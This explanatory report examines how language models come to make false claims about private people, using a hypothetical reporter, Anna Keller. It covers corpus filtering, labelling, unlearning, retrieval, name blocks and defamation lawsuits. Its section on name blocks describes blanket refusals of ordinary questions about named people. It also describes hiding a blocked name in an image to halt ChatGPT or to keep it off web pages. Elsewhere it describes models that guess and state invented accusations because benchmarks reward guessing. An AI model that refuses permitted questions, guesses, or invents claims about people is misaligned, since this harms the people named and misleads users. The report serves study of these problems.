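A stricter developer might include only large, well-known sites. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest 2% of sites supplied 65% of the data in the DataComp-LM project's web corpus. Keeping only those sites would remove about a third of the data and 98% of the sites, including many of the local papers and club newsletters that are the only sites to mention most private people. If Keller's newspaper were too small to qualify, her 300 reports would be removed, while the caption would remain on every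 large site that ran the agency's photograph. The corpus would contain fewer copies of the error but much less text that contradicts it.

Site owners can also opt out by asking crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe an open Swiss model whose developers applied these requests retroactively. They took the million English-language sites and the million other sites that contributed the most text, and read each site's file as it stood in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they dropped its text going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

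The aim was to respect consent, and accuracy could improve or worsen as a result. If Keller's newspaper blocks AI crawlers, the corpus loses all her reports, including those from years when it allowed crawling. If a site that ran the caption has closed, there is no file to read. The Apertus team treated text from such sites as usable, so the caption would stay in the corpus, even though nobody can now correct it on the site.

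Reputable sources also publish allegations that later fail. A newspaper may accurately report that police have charged a man with fraud. If a court acquits him a year later, the original report contains no error to correct, and the newspaper may report the acquittal briefly or not at all. A model could learn from these pages to call him a fraudster, although every page came from a reputable source.

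### Circular sourcing

Imagine that a Wikipedia editor adds Keller's supposed fraud trial to an article, citing one of the 120 news sites. A magazine writer takes the claim from Wikipedia, and another editor later cites the magazine as further support. Through this circular sourcing, each page now has a respectable source, although they all depend on one caption.

A filter that evaluates each site separately would accept all three. A filter that scores sites by how often they agree with others would do worse. Each copy of the error would raise the scores of the other sites that repeat it, and the three sites with the correction would receive lower scores because they disagree.

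Models can learn the same rule. In the experiment with made-up newspapers, Li and colleagues found that the model's preference for one set of newspapers grew stronger as a larger majority of the other text agreed with those newspapers. The model had no way to detect whether anyone had checked the claims in that majority.

To break a circular chain of citations, a developer has to trace each claim to its earliest page, using publication dates, credit lines and links. Dates can mislead, because a site may show a new date after a small edit. The developer also needs to record which page originally cited which, because a Wikipedia article may later cite only a magazine that took the claim from it.

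### Quality classifiers

To filter web text for quality, developers train a small model to predict the ratings that people or a language model gave to a set of pages, then keep the pages with the highest predicted scores. Much of the English text used to train Apertus came from a corpus selected for educational content. The first stage of training used a version that keeps roughly a third of the pages, and the second used one that keeps roughly a tenth. For 20 other languages, the team used classifiers to select structured, knowledge-rich text.

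None of these classifiers checks whether a page's claims about a person are true. A report of a burglary trial isn't educational in the usual sense, so a strict filter may discard most local court news, whether true or false. The same filter could keep a well-organised biography that includes an invented conviction.

The Apertus team also filtered part of the corpus for toxicity, removing the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. The filter's main training data covered five categories, including violence and abuse. The filter could therefore have removed detailed reports of assault trials, although Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't report how it treated court news. If it removed Keller's reports on violent crime, the corpus would lose some of her bylines but keep a mildly worded sentence calling her a fraud defendant.

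### Removing personal data

The Apertus team searched for three kinds of personal data: email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and international bank account numbers. These have fixed formats, so simple pattern matching can find them. The team replaced each match with a marker but left mathematical text and code unchanged, because the patterns often matched things there that weren't personal data.

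The list did not include names, so all the sentences about Keller would stay. Her work email address would be removed, although its domain is one of the details that distinguish her from the burglar.

Apertus was also trained with the Goldfish objective, a safeguard against memorization. The training software ignored the model's predictions for about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, which makes it harder for the model to learn a passage word for word. This strongly suppressed exact reproduction of book passages, even those the model had seen 128 times. General benchmark scores held up, which suggests that the model was still learning facts. It might therefore still answer that Keller was the defendant, even if it couldn't recite the caption.

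A filter could also remove names, but it has to recognise them first. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* Their benchmark, AMBENCH, contains more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into five short texts that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models to find the personal data.

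Recall, the share of names that a model found, was 20% to 40% lower for ambiguous names than for 200 popular American first names. GPT-5 found 97% of the popular names, 72% of the ambiguous ones and only 12% of those that resemble minerals. Two conventional tools found 83% and 72% of the ambiguous names. The texts were deliberately difficult, and human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a sample of names that models often missed.

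Newer models do much better. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names. But running a large model over trillions of tokens is expensive, so developers may still choose a cheaper tool with lower recall. Keller's surname could be hard to identify in German, where "Keller" also means "cellar" and every noun is capitalized.

If its misses are random, even a filter that finds 95% of the mentions of Keller's name would leave it in six of the 120 false captions on average, and would have an 86% chance (0.95³) of removing it from all three corrections. Removing names also removes true facts, including those about politicians and other public figures, whom users have good reason to ask about.

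### Putting the source beside the text

Labelling avoids these losses by keeping the text. Gao and colleagues put the name of each page's site, such as en.wikipedia.org, above its text for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% because users' questions don't come with a web address. This last step was essential, since a model that saw site names throughout training averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training.

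A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained using both steps scored 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so labelling reduced the data needed by a third. The gain was small, and Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, though they argue that results would vary little between runs.

Gao and colleagues then replaced every site name with a random string, and the benefit was the same. The labels therefore helped by showing which pages came from the same site, and the model didn't need to recognise Wikipedia's name. The researchers leave open whether the model learned to give more weight to useful groups of pages or just organised the text better, regardless of quality.

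Finer labels seem to work better than coarse ones. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion, while quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) attributes the gap to the labels' level of detail, since a more finely graded quality score did speed up training. In Keller's case, even a site's name is too coarse, because the caption and the correction may come from the same site. A useful label would also have to identify the agency, the date and the kind of text, such as a photo caption.

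The benchmark most relevant to false claims was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Labelling raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but ordinary training with more data raised it to 37.8. None of the ten benchmarks measured false accusations against individuals.

### Labels, junk text and citations

In 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies to test whether a label helps a model learn from good text in a mostly poor corpus. One-eighth of the training text was "useful" and covered a limited number of people, each of whom appeared 100 times in training. The other seven-eighths was "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom appeared once or not at all.

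The junk text reduced the amount of useful knowledge the model stored, relative to its size, by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction was only twofold. They compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and they did not tell the model in advance what the token meant.

In this experiment, "useful" text was text that repeated its facts often, whether or not they were true. Both the useful and the junk biographies described invented people, and the junk was no less accurate. By this standard, 120 copies of a false caption could count as useful text, and the only page about a private person could count as junk. In another test, the junk repeated facts about just 1,000 people, and it didn't harm the model's learning of the useful text. The experiment supports labelling to help models retain what a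 source repeats, but it doesn't show that they can detect the source's errors.

A label can also let a model cite its training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents, each mixing facts about two to four invented people. They gave every document an identifier, trained the model to answer questions about half of the documents and cite their identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

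The position of the identifier mattered a great deal. When it came after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers. Without identifiers, the model answered 80.9% correctly. Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end of each document mostly failed, unless the model first recited the rest of the document. Repeating the identifier after every sentence made the training text about 80% longer, and the method also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Because those copies make training more expensive, Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying the method only to selected reliable sources, such as Wikipedia.

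They also found that the way a model is trained can cause it to misattribute text. To save computing time, developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence. When the model could use text from the previous document in the sequence, it attached identifiers to facts from the wrong document, so the researchers blocked access between documents. The same could plausibly happen with names if the document before one of Keller's reports described somebody else's crime.

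Citations of this kind would help trace the accusation against Keller. But each fact in the experiment appeared in exactly one document, so it is unclear which document a model would cite for a caption with 120 copies, or whether it would cite the correction.

### Labels as signs of reliability

Developers label text by source in the hope that a model will learn less from sources that have often been wrong. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

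In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on questions and answers about the strings, along with statements of whom each string stood for. Statements that began with one random tag always matched the answers, and statements with another tag never did. In the second stage, they trained it only on correct statements about new strings, some with the first tag and some with the second. The model then answered questions about the new strings more accurately when the statements about them had carried the previously reliable tag. The difference was small but held up across 20 runs.

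The questions contained no tags, so the label had changed what the model absorbed during training. This matters because users won't name a source when they ask who Keller is. But labelling text as unreliable is less effective than deleting it. In the first stage, wrong statements made the model's answers slightly worse than having no statements at all, even though their tag always signalled an error. When the researchers asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which they couldn't explain.

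A model can also learn from a number in a label. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, all the conflicting biographies were labelled with the same made-up newspaper, and the labels differed only in the volume number, which was below 1,000 for one version and above it for the other. The model learned which range usually agreed with the rest of the text. If the corpus contained enough examples of corrections, a model might similarly learn that later reports are more reliable than earlier ones.

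These results all concern recall of simple facts. Berglund and colleagues, whose model learned to follow the more reliable of two news outlets, also tested whether a model would act on the better source's description, but their early results were inconclusive. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used facts about real people, such as their occupations and dates of birth, but none of the labelling experiments tested accusations against real people.

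### Keeping bylines and captions in place

A label for the whole page still doesn't show what each person on it did. Many news pages mark the author, date and photo captions in their HTML, so the extractor could preserve some of this information by writing "Reporter: Anna Keller" above an article and "Photo caption:" before a caption. This would keep a caption from running into a paragraph about someone else and add only a few words to each page.

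Restoring bylines without a role such as "Reporter" might increase role reversal, because a bare "Anna Keller" above 300 trial stories places her name near hundreds of crimes. A developer could test this by training small models on the same articles with no byline, a bare name, or a name with a role, then asking each model who stood trial. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

A labelled caption can still be false. If Anna Keller was not the defendant, the label in "Photo caption: Anna Keller, the defendant" gives the model the source of the text but does not correct the error.

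### Linking each name to a person

To prevent people with the same name from being mixed up, software can try to identify which person each page is about. It groups pages that share a name, compares details such as employer, age, address and dates, and gives each probable person an identifier or a short description. Labels such as "Anna Keller, the court reporter" and "Anna Keller, convicted of burglary in 2009" could then separate the two people in the corpus.

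The experiment with random strings offers some support for identifiers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model could learn facts about a person under a meaningless string almost as well as under the real name, as long as the string stayed the same. Word order also mattered, since statements helped very little when the string came after the name it stood for. A developer should probably write the description after the name, as in "Anna Keller, the court reporter", because most questions about her will start from her name.

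Linking would not correct the agency's caption. The photograph does show the reporter, so accurate software would attach the accusation to her more firmly. A wrong link would do more damage, because it would merge the two women on every page it covered. Linking also requires the details that privacy filters remove, and it produces a file on every private person named in the corpus. A developer could reduce that risk by linking only names that appear near accusations and deleting the comparison details afterwards.

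### Carrying corrections through to copies

Publishers' corrections rarely reach the copies, as Gracia found with EU laws and scientific papers. A developer could spread them in these steps:

1. Collect corrections and retractions from agencies, publishers and courts, with the date and the original wording.
2. Search the corpus for that wording, including lightly edited versions.
3. Check that each match makes the same claim about the same person.
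4. Replace the false sentence with the corrected one, or delete it, and record the change.

In the last step, replacing false sentences reduces the false share of the text much more than deleting them. Suppose the search finds 108 of the 120 false captions. If the developer deletes them, 12 false captions and three corrections remain, so 80% of the text on the question is still false. If the developer replaces them with correct captions, there are 12 false statements and 111 correct ones, and the false share is about 10%. Replacing text changes what a publisher wrote, so some developers may prefer to leave the sentence and add a dated note. But the tests of tags suggest that a warning only partly cancels the effect of a false statement.

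The check in the third step protects other people from new errors. A search for "the defendant in the fraud trial" will also find accurate reports about the real defendant, and replacing his name or role would make those reports wrong.

Finding acquittals requires a different search, because the report of the charge was accurate and no publisher has corrected it. The developer would have to match the report of the charge with the report of the acquittal by court, case number and defendant, then add the outcome to the earlier one. Court records could supply the outcome, but a developer who has blocked records sites may no longer have them.

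All of this has to happen before deduplication. If the pipeline keeps one of the 123 pages at random, it has a 2.4% chance of keeping a page with the correct version. Replacing 108 of the false captions first raises that chance to 90%.

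## Correcting false claims after training

Changes to a corpus only help models that developers have yet to train. If a chatbot is already telling users that Anna Keller stood trial for fraud, its developer can respond faster by training the model to decline when it is unsure, making it answer from current web pages, blocking her name, or altering its parameters to change or remove what it retained about her.

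### Training a model to decline

Developers can collect questions that a model often gets wrong and train it to answer "I don't know". They can also reward correct answers, penalise wrong ones and give "I don't know" a score in between. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing still scores higher on average than declining. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing.

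Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They doubt that more hallucination tests would help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

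They propose changing the scoring of existing benchmarks. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, declining would earn zero, and a wrong answer would cost:

penalty = t / (1 − t)

If the model has a probability p of being right and the confidence threshold is t, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline. A developer could reasonably set a higher threshold for accusations than for job titles.

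Some tests, including AA-Omniscience, already penalise wrong answers but not declining to answer. AA-Omniscience covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on a harder version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

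That model answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models give a wrong answer in only 4% of the cases where they don't give a correct one.

Nobody seems to have published such scores for questions about little-known people, but other tests suggest that these questions are difficult. *HalluHard* (2026) compared questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers with questions about invented ones. Models did poorly on the obscure items and declined more often when the item didn't exist. Keller is real but obscure, so a test that uses only invented reporters could overestimate how often a model will decline to answer questions about her. The models also declined much more often on short questions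 than in long, open-ended answers, so a model that declines to say whether Keller has a conviction might still say she has one when writing her biography.

Training a model to decline more questions can also make it less useful. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

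Having a model decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't prevent it from repeating a false claim it has learned well. If 120 copies of the caption have made "defendant" the most likely answer, the model's confidence may exceed any reasonable threshold. Asking it several times and comparing the answers doesn't solve this, because it can repeat the same error each time.

### Answering from current pages

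Retrieval lets a correction reach users without changing the model. If Keller's newspaper publishes a page saying she covered the trial, a search can find it the same week. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, includes evidence that models readily accept a coherent account that contradicts what they learned in training if it is the only outside account in the prompt.

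Developers can strengthen this effect. One method that Huang describes, context-aware decoding, calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, with the fetched pages and without them. It then favours words that the pages made more likely:

score = a · log P(with pages) − b · log P(without pages)

Suppose the only possible words are "reporter" and "defendant", and a correct page raises the probability of "reporter" from 10% to 40%. "Defendant" is still more likely, at 60%. With a = 2 and b = 1, the method raises "reporter" to 80%. But the method can't distinguish true pages from false ones. If the model started at 10% for "defendant" and the false caption raised that to 40%, the same calculation would raise "defendant" to 80%.

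Search can therefore introduce an error that the model never learned, and it can return several copies of the same error. Huang warns against treating the copies as confirmation, but models may do so, as in Schuster and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tables.

Searching in several steps can also lead to the wrong person. Suppose the first search for Anna Keller finds the burglar's records page, and the software adds the burglar's home town to the next search. Every later page may then match the first, and the answer will be a consistent account of another woman's life.

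An answer can also cite a page that doesn't support it. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a lawsuit by James Keene, an author who says he is a former FBI operative. According to his complaint, a Google summary in May 2025 contained the claim that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. He alleges that similar claims continued into September 2026, long after he told Google they were false. No court has established whether these allegations are true.

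A product that answers questions about people could reduce these errors with the following checks:

1. Add a detail that identifies the person, such as her employer, to the search.
2. Discard pages about anyone else, and ask the user which person they mean if this is unclear.
3. Group copied passages and count each group as one source.
4. Keep the publisher, date and any correction notice beside each passage.
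5. Confirm that the cited page makes every accusation in the answer, and makes it about the right person.

The evidence for source labels is modest. Huang describes ASTUTE RAG, a system that tracks where each passage came from and groups the accounts that agree. Keeping the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of general knowledge questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, for an overall gain of 0.6 points. Labels may matter more when one passage explicitly corrects another, as in Gracia's test with EU laws.

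### Blocking a name

A developer can also put a filter between the model and the user that stops any answer containing a particular name. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". 404 Media found that the names of the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley had the same effect, and that typing one of these names anywhere in a prompt produced an error message.

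Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists three more names that made ChatGPT stop responding: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's API, which suggests that the filter was part of the chatbot and the model itself had not changed. Ars Technica thinks the filtering may have started in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false bribery claims about Hood within the 28 days he had given it. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that Scorza's block apparently followed a request to delete his data. Zittrain said he had never asked for a block.

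OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block within days. The other names stayed blocked. Turley, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, told The New York Times (*Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*) that the program had then "effectively erased" him. In April 2025, the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America found that ChatGPT still refused to answer questions about him.

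Blocking a name affects everyone who has it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who can't get help sorting a class list because one pupil is called David Mayer. The name had already caused trouble for a theatre professor in Manchester, because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used it as an alias. The professor's family said his travel plans were thwarted and his payments were frozen. He died in 2023, and OpenAI would not say whether the block was related to him.

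Blocking a name also lets other people interrupt the chatbot. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid "David Mayer" in faint type in an image of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website could add a blocked name to its pages to keep the chatbot from reading them.

A block on Keller's name would stop the accusation in most answers that use her full name, but it would also stop the correction. Users couldn't get a summary of a trial report with her byline, or any information about the other Anna Keller. A simple text match could still miss answers that call her "A. Keller" or misspell her name.

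### Editing a stored fact

Fact editing changes a model's answer about one subject by making a small, calculated change to its parameters. ROME, a 2022 method by Meng and colleagues, treats a layer in the middle of the model as a lookup table. The key is the internal activity that a name produces, and the value is the layer's output, which affects what the model writes about that name. ROME finds a value that would lead to the desired answer, then changes the layer so that the name's key produces that value, altering the output for other keys as little as possible.

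An edit for Keller could make the model complete "Anna Keller's role in the fraud trial was" with "reporter". The edit requires access to the parameters, so only the developer of a commercial model can make it. Because the two women share a name, they also have the same key when a question gives no context, and an edit meant for the reporter could also change the answers about the burglar.

An edit may also correct the answer to the question it targets but leave answers to related questions wrong. Changing what a model writes after Keller's name doesn't necessarily change its answer to "Who was the defendant in the fraud trial?" The models that Tian and Rizoiu retrained on the correct capital cities had a similar problem.

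Further training on corrections has its own risk. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning a model on new information can lower its hallucination rate at first and raise it later. None of these experiments tested accusations against real people.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on a particular text. Wei and colleagues tested it on their largest Hubble model. They tried to unlearn half of the invented biographies that appeared 256 times in its training data and preserve the rest. They then measured how often the model picked the correct missing detail when the prompt contained all the text before it.

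The matching model trained without the biographies provided an unusually clear standard for success. The altered model should have done no better than that model on the biographies chosen for removal, while performing as before on everything else.

Wei and colleagues tried three methods with a range of settings. Two of them, RMU and Representation Rerouting, disrupt the internal activity that the unwanted text produces. The third, SatImp, adjusts all the model's parameters to make that text less probable. None met the standard. All three weakened the model's recall of the chosen biographies, but also of those it was supposed to keep. Performance fell even on biographies the model had never seen, where it could only have been using general patterns, such as which names are common in which countries.

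SatImp came closest to the target. To protect other knowledge, the methods also train on text the model should retain. Wei and colleagues first used Wikipedia text for this. When they used the biographies they wanted to keep, the overall pattern was the same, and the other two methods did worse.

The biographies were hard to separate because they shared a template, as many records pages about real people do. Removing the burglary record of one Anna Keller could therefore damage accurate information about her namesake or about strangers on the same site. Unlearning also doesn't supply a correct answer. If it weakens the link between Keller and "defendant" without teaching the model that she is a reporter, its answer may be a guess.

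It also has no effect on what a search finds. For *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a search agent that starts with a few details about someone and assembles a profile from public pages. More than 90% of the facts were accurate, and each profile took under 10 minutes and cost less than $3. Even after the false caption is removed from a model, the model could retrieve it just as easily through a search.

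### Choosing between the fixes

Nobody seems to have compared all these fixes on the same false claims about people, so the table gives estimates based on how each fix works.

| Fix | Speed | Cost | Reach | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name block | Hours or days | Very low | One product, and everyone with that name | Until the developer lifts it |
| Retrieval with source checks | Days, if correct pages exist | Extra computing for each answer | Many people, but only in products that search | As long as the search finds the correct pages |
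| Training to decline | The next model update | Moderate | Every little-known person the model is asked about | Until the next model, which needs the same training |
| Fact editing | Days, including tests | Low for each fact | One claim in one model | Until a new model replaces the edited one |
| Unlearning | Days or weeks | Moderate, mostly for checking the damage | The chosen text in one model | Until a new model trains on the same text |
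| Corpus changes | The next full training run | Low if a run is already planned, very high otherwise | Every model trained on that corpus | As long as the developer applies them to new crawls |

The choice of correction should depend as much on what caused the false claim as on how quickly the correction works. Training the model to decline is best suited to cases where it invents claims, because it has little real information to lose. If the model is merging two people with the same name, the product should ask which one the user means and search for pages about that person. Blocks and edits are a poor choice in this case because both depend on the shared name.

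When a model repeats a false claim published online, the quickest step is to get the websites to correct or remove their copies, which helps any product that searches the web. Editing the model's parameters can correct answers given without search until the developer corrects the corpus and trains a new model. If the model misreads accurate pages, editing its parameters to remove a stored claim is unlikely to help, and the developer should check each accusation against the page it cites.

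Role reversal is the hardest error to fix after training. Keller has covered many trials, so correcting her role in one leaves the errors about the others, and unlearning her accurate reports would remove the evidence that she is a reporter. Retrieving her staff page when the model answers could help immediately. A lasting fix would probably require training text that states her role beside her byline, but this is still untested.

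For any of these causes, a developer can block the name as a stopgap if the accusation is serious and the person agrees. After any fix, the developer should rerun the original questions with search on and off, in both the app and the API. The test should include other people with the same name, because a repair is most likely to harm them. The developer should also repeat the test after each update, since the accusations against Bernklau returned within days of their removal.

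## Judging legal responsibility for false claims about people

If a developer's fixes fail or come too late, the person accused may go to court or to a regulator. What they must prove depends on where they file. In the United States, a claimant must show that the company was at fault. A German court, without requiring proof of fault, has ordered Google to stop publishing false summaries. Under EU data protection law, a company must be able to show that it took reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate.

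### What a US claimant has to prove

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a guide from a US law firm, lists four elements of defamation: a false statement of fact about the claimant, publication to a third party, fault and harm. Suppose Anna Keller sues because a chatbot told users she had stood trial for fraud.

She could easily prove that the statement was false. Finding the agency's caption in the training corpus would explain the error, but the developer could still be liable, since repeating someone else's libel is generally libel too. Proving that the statement is about her can be harder. If the chatbot wrote only that "Anna Keller has a burglary conviction", the developer could reply that this is true of her namesake. That reply would fail if the answer also named her newspaper. She would also have to show that a reasonable reader would take the answer as fact, which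 developers dispute by pointing to their warnings about mistakes.

If the company counts as the speaker, one reader is enough for publication. Keller's own tests don't count, so she needs a witness or the developer's logs. The company may argue that it isn't the speaker. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects website operators from liability for content that someone else provided. Quinn Emanuel considers its effect on AI output unsettled, while the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 gives no protection. Evidence about duplicates could matter here, because a developer whose model recited the agency's caption word for word has a better argument that someone else provided the content than one whose model merged details about two women.

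The fault a claimant must prove depends on who she is. A private person generally has to show negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show actual malice, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, whether or not it acted out of spite. The presence of 120 copies in the corpus does not by itself prove either kind of fault. Evidence that the team skipped an easy and effective precaution could help prove negligence. An email in which an engineer acknowledged the agency's correction and decided to leave the caption in place could help prove actual malice.

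Harm might mean lost work or distress. Quinn Emanuel notes that courts may presume damage in some cases, but that on matters of public concern even a private person may first need to prove actual malice. The copies could weaken Keller's proof of harm, because the developer could blame the 120 websites for the damage. Her best witness would be an editor who cancelled a contract after reading the chatbot's answer and none of the websites.

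### Why OpenAI won against Walters

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in the lawsuit brought by Mark Walters, the radio host falsely accused of embezzlement in ChatGPT's output. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media law blog Inforrm, identifies three grounds, each of which would have been enough to defeat the lawsuit.

The first was that a reasonable reader in the recipient's position could not have taken the answer as fact. The only recipient was the journalist Frederick Riehl. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the document he linked to, and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Riehl had seen it invent things before. He also had the real complaint, and within about ninety minutes he had worked out that the answer was untrue.

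The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its model could hallucinate and released it anyway. The court held that this established neither negligence nor actual malice, and it credited evidence of OpenAI's work to reduce hallucinations. The third ground was harm. Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damage, and the court found no basis for presumed or punitive damages.

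The first and third grounds would help a developer much less if thousands of people had seen the answer and one of them had acted on it. The second ground applies more broadly, though it still depended on the evidence each side presented.

### Claims against Google

Three US cases involve answers that more people may have seen. None has reached a verdict.

| Case | What the claimant says Google's AI falsely stated | Latest reported step |
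| --- | --- | --- |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware state court | He had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record | The judge refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google*, federal court in Illinois | He was serving a life sentence for murder | The judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended his complaint on October 14 |
| *LTL LED v. Google*, Minnesota | The state's attorney general had sued the company | A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026 |

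Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements he says its AI made between August 14 and October 17, 2025. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams had to treat his allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Delaware's standard is lower than that of the federal courts. Google accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't settle that question.

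Some of the allegations rest on weak evidence. Starbuck says Google's AI "admitted" that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against him. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to its operator's usage records or its designers' intentions, so both admissions may well be made up. Google says Starbuck misused developer tools to induce false output, and it told the court that manipulative inputs had produced the admission of bias. Adams declined to assume this before discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. The full prompts could then show whether leading questions produced the statements.

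The allegations about notice are more substantial. Starbuck complained publicly about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained again in February 2024. Google's legal department received letters from him dated July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams hadn't seen the letters and didn't know which claims they identified, but she found it possible that the responsible people had read them and done nothing.

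Starbuck will eventually have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people at Google responsible for the output acted with actual malice. The 22 statements came after the Bard complaints, which serve only as possible evidence of what Google knew, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the case as one about Bard.

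Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had decided that case after discovery, with the warnings in evidence. She had no record of which disclaimers Google's users had seen.

The disclaimer is also in dispute in James Keene's case. Google argues that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the judge couldn't dismiss the case on that ground because the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene has to prove actual malice.

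Keene says that he complained three times in mid-2025 and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". His amended complaint alleges that an AI Overview again said he had been given a life sentence in June 2026, and that other Overviews called him a "drug/gun dealer" in July and a drug "kingpin" in September. If he can prove this, the June statement is the strongest evidence that Google ignored his complaints, because it repeated the claim he had reported, while the other two made new accusations. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

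LTL LED, a solar company that trades as Wolf River Electric, has the clearest evidence of harm. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company, citing pages that did not support the claim. The company says the cancelled contracts were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and claims total damages of $110 million to $210 million. The case had not gone to trial as of February 2026.

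### The Munich injunction

Google lost a case in Germany in which the key issue was a confusion between companies. Two related Munich publishers found that when users searched for the name of their online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On January 20 and 26, 2026, the AI Overviews for the suggested search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about another business, and the warning didn't mention the publishers.

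The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A similar overview appeared on February 10, and Google asked for more information on February 24. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the other business.

The Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible for statements in an AI Overview (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). German law normally protects search engines until someone notifies them of an obvious violation, because they only help users find other people's pages. The court found that an AI Overview is Google's own content, because the AI had written the answer in its own words and structure and had connected companies in ways that none of the cited pages did.

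Google argued that users could check the links. The court compared the overview to a headline or teaser that readers understand without reading further, and held that being able to check it does not remove liability. It also noted that the publishers couldn't have sued the linked sites, since those sites hadn't made the accusation. Without a claim against Google, the publishers would have had no adequate remedy.

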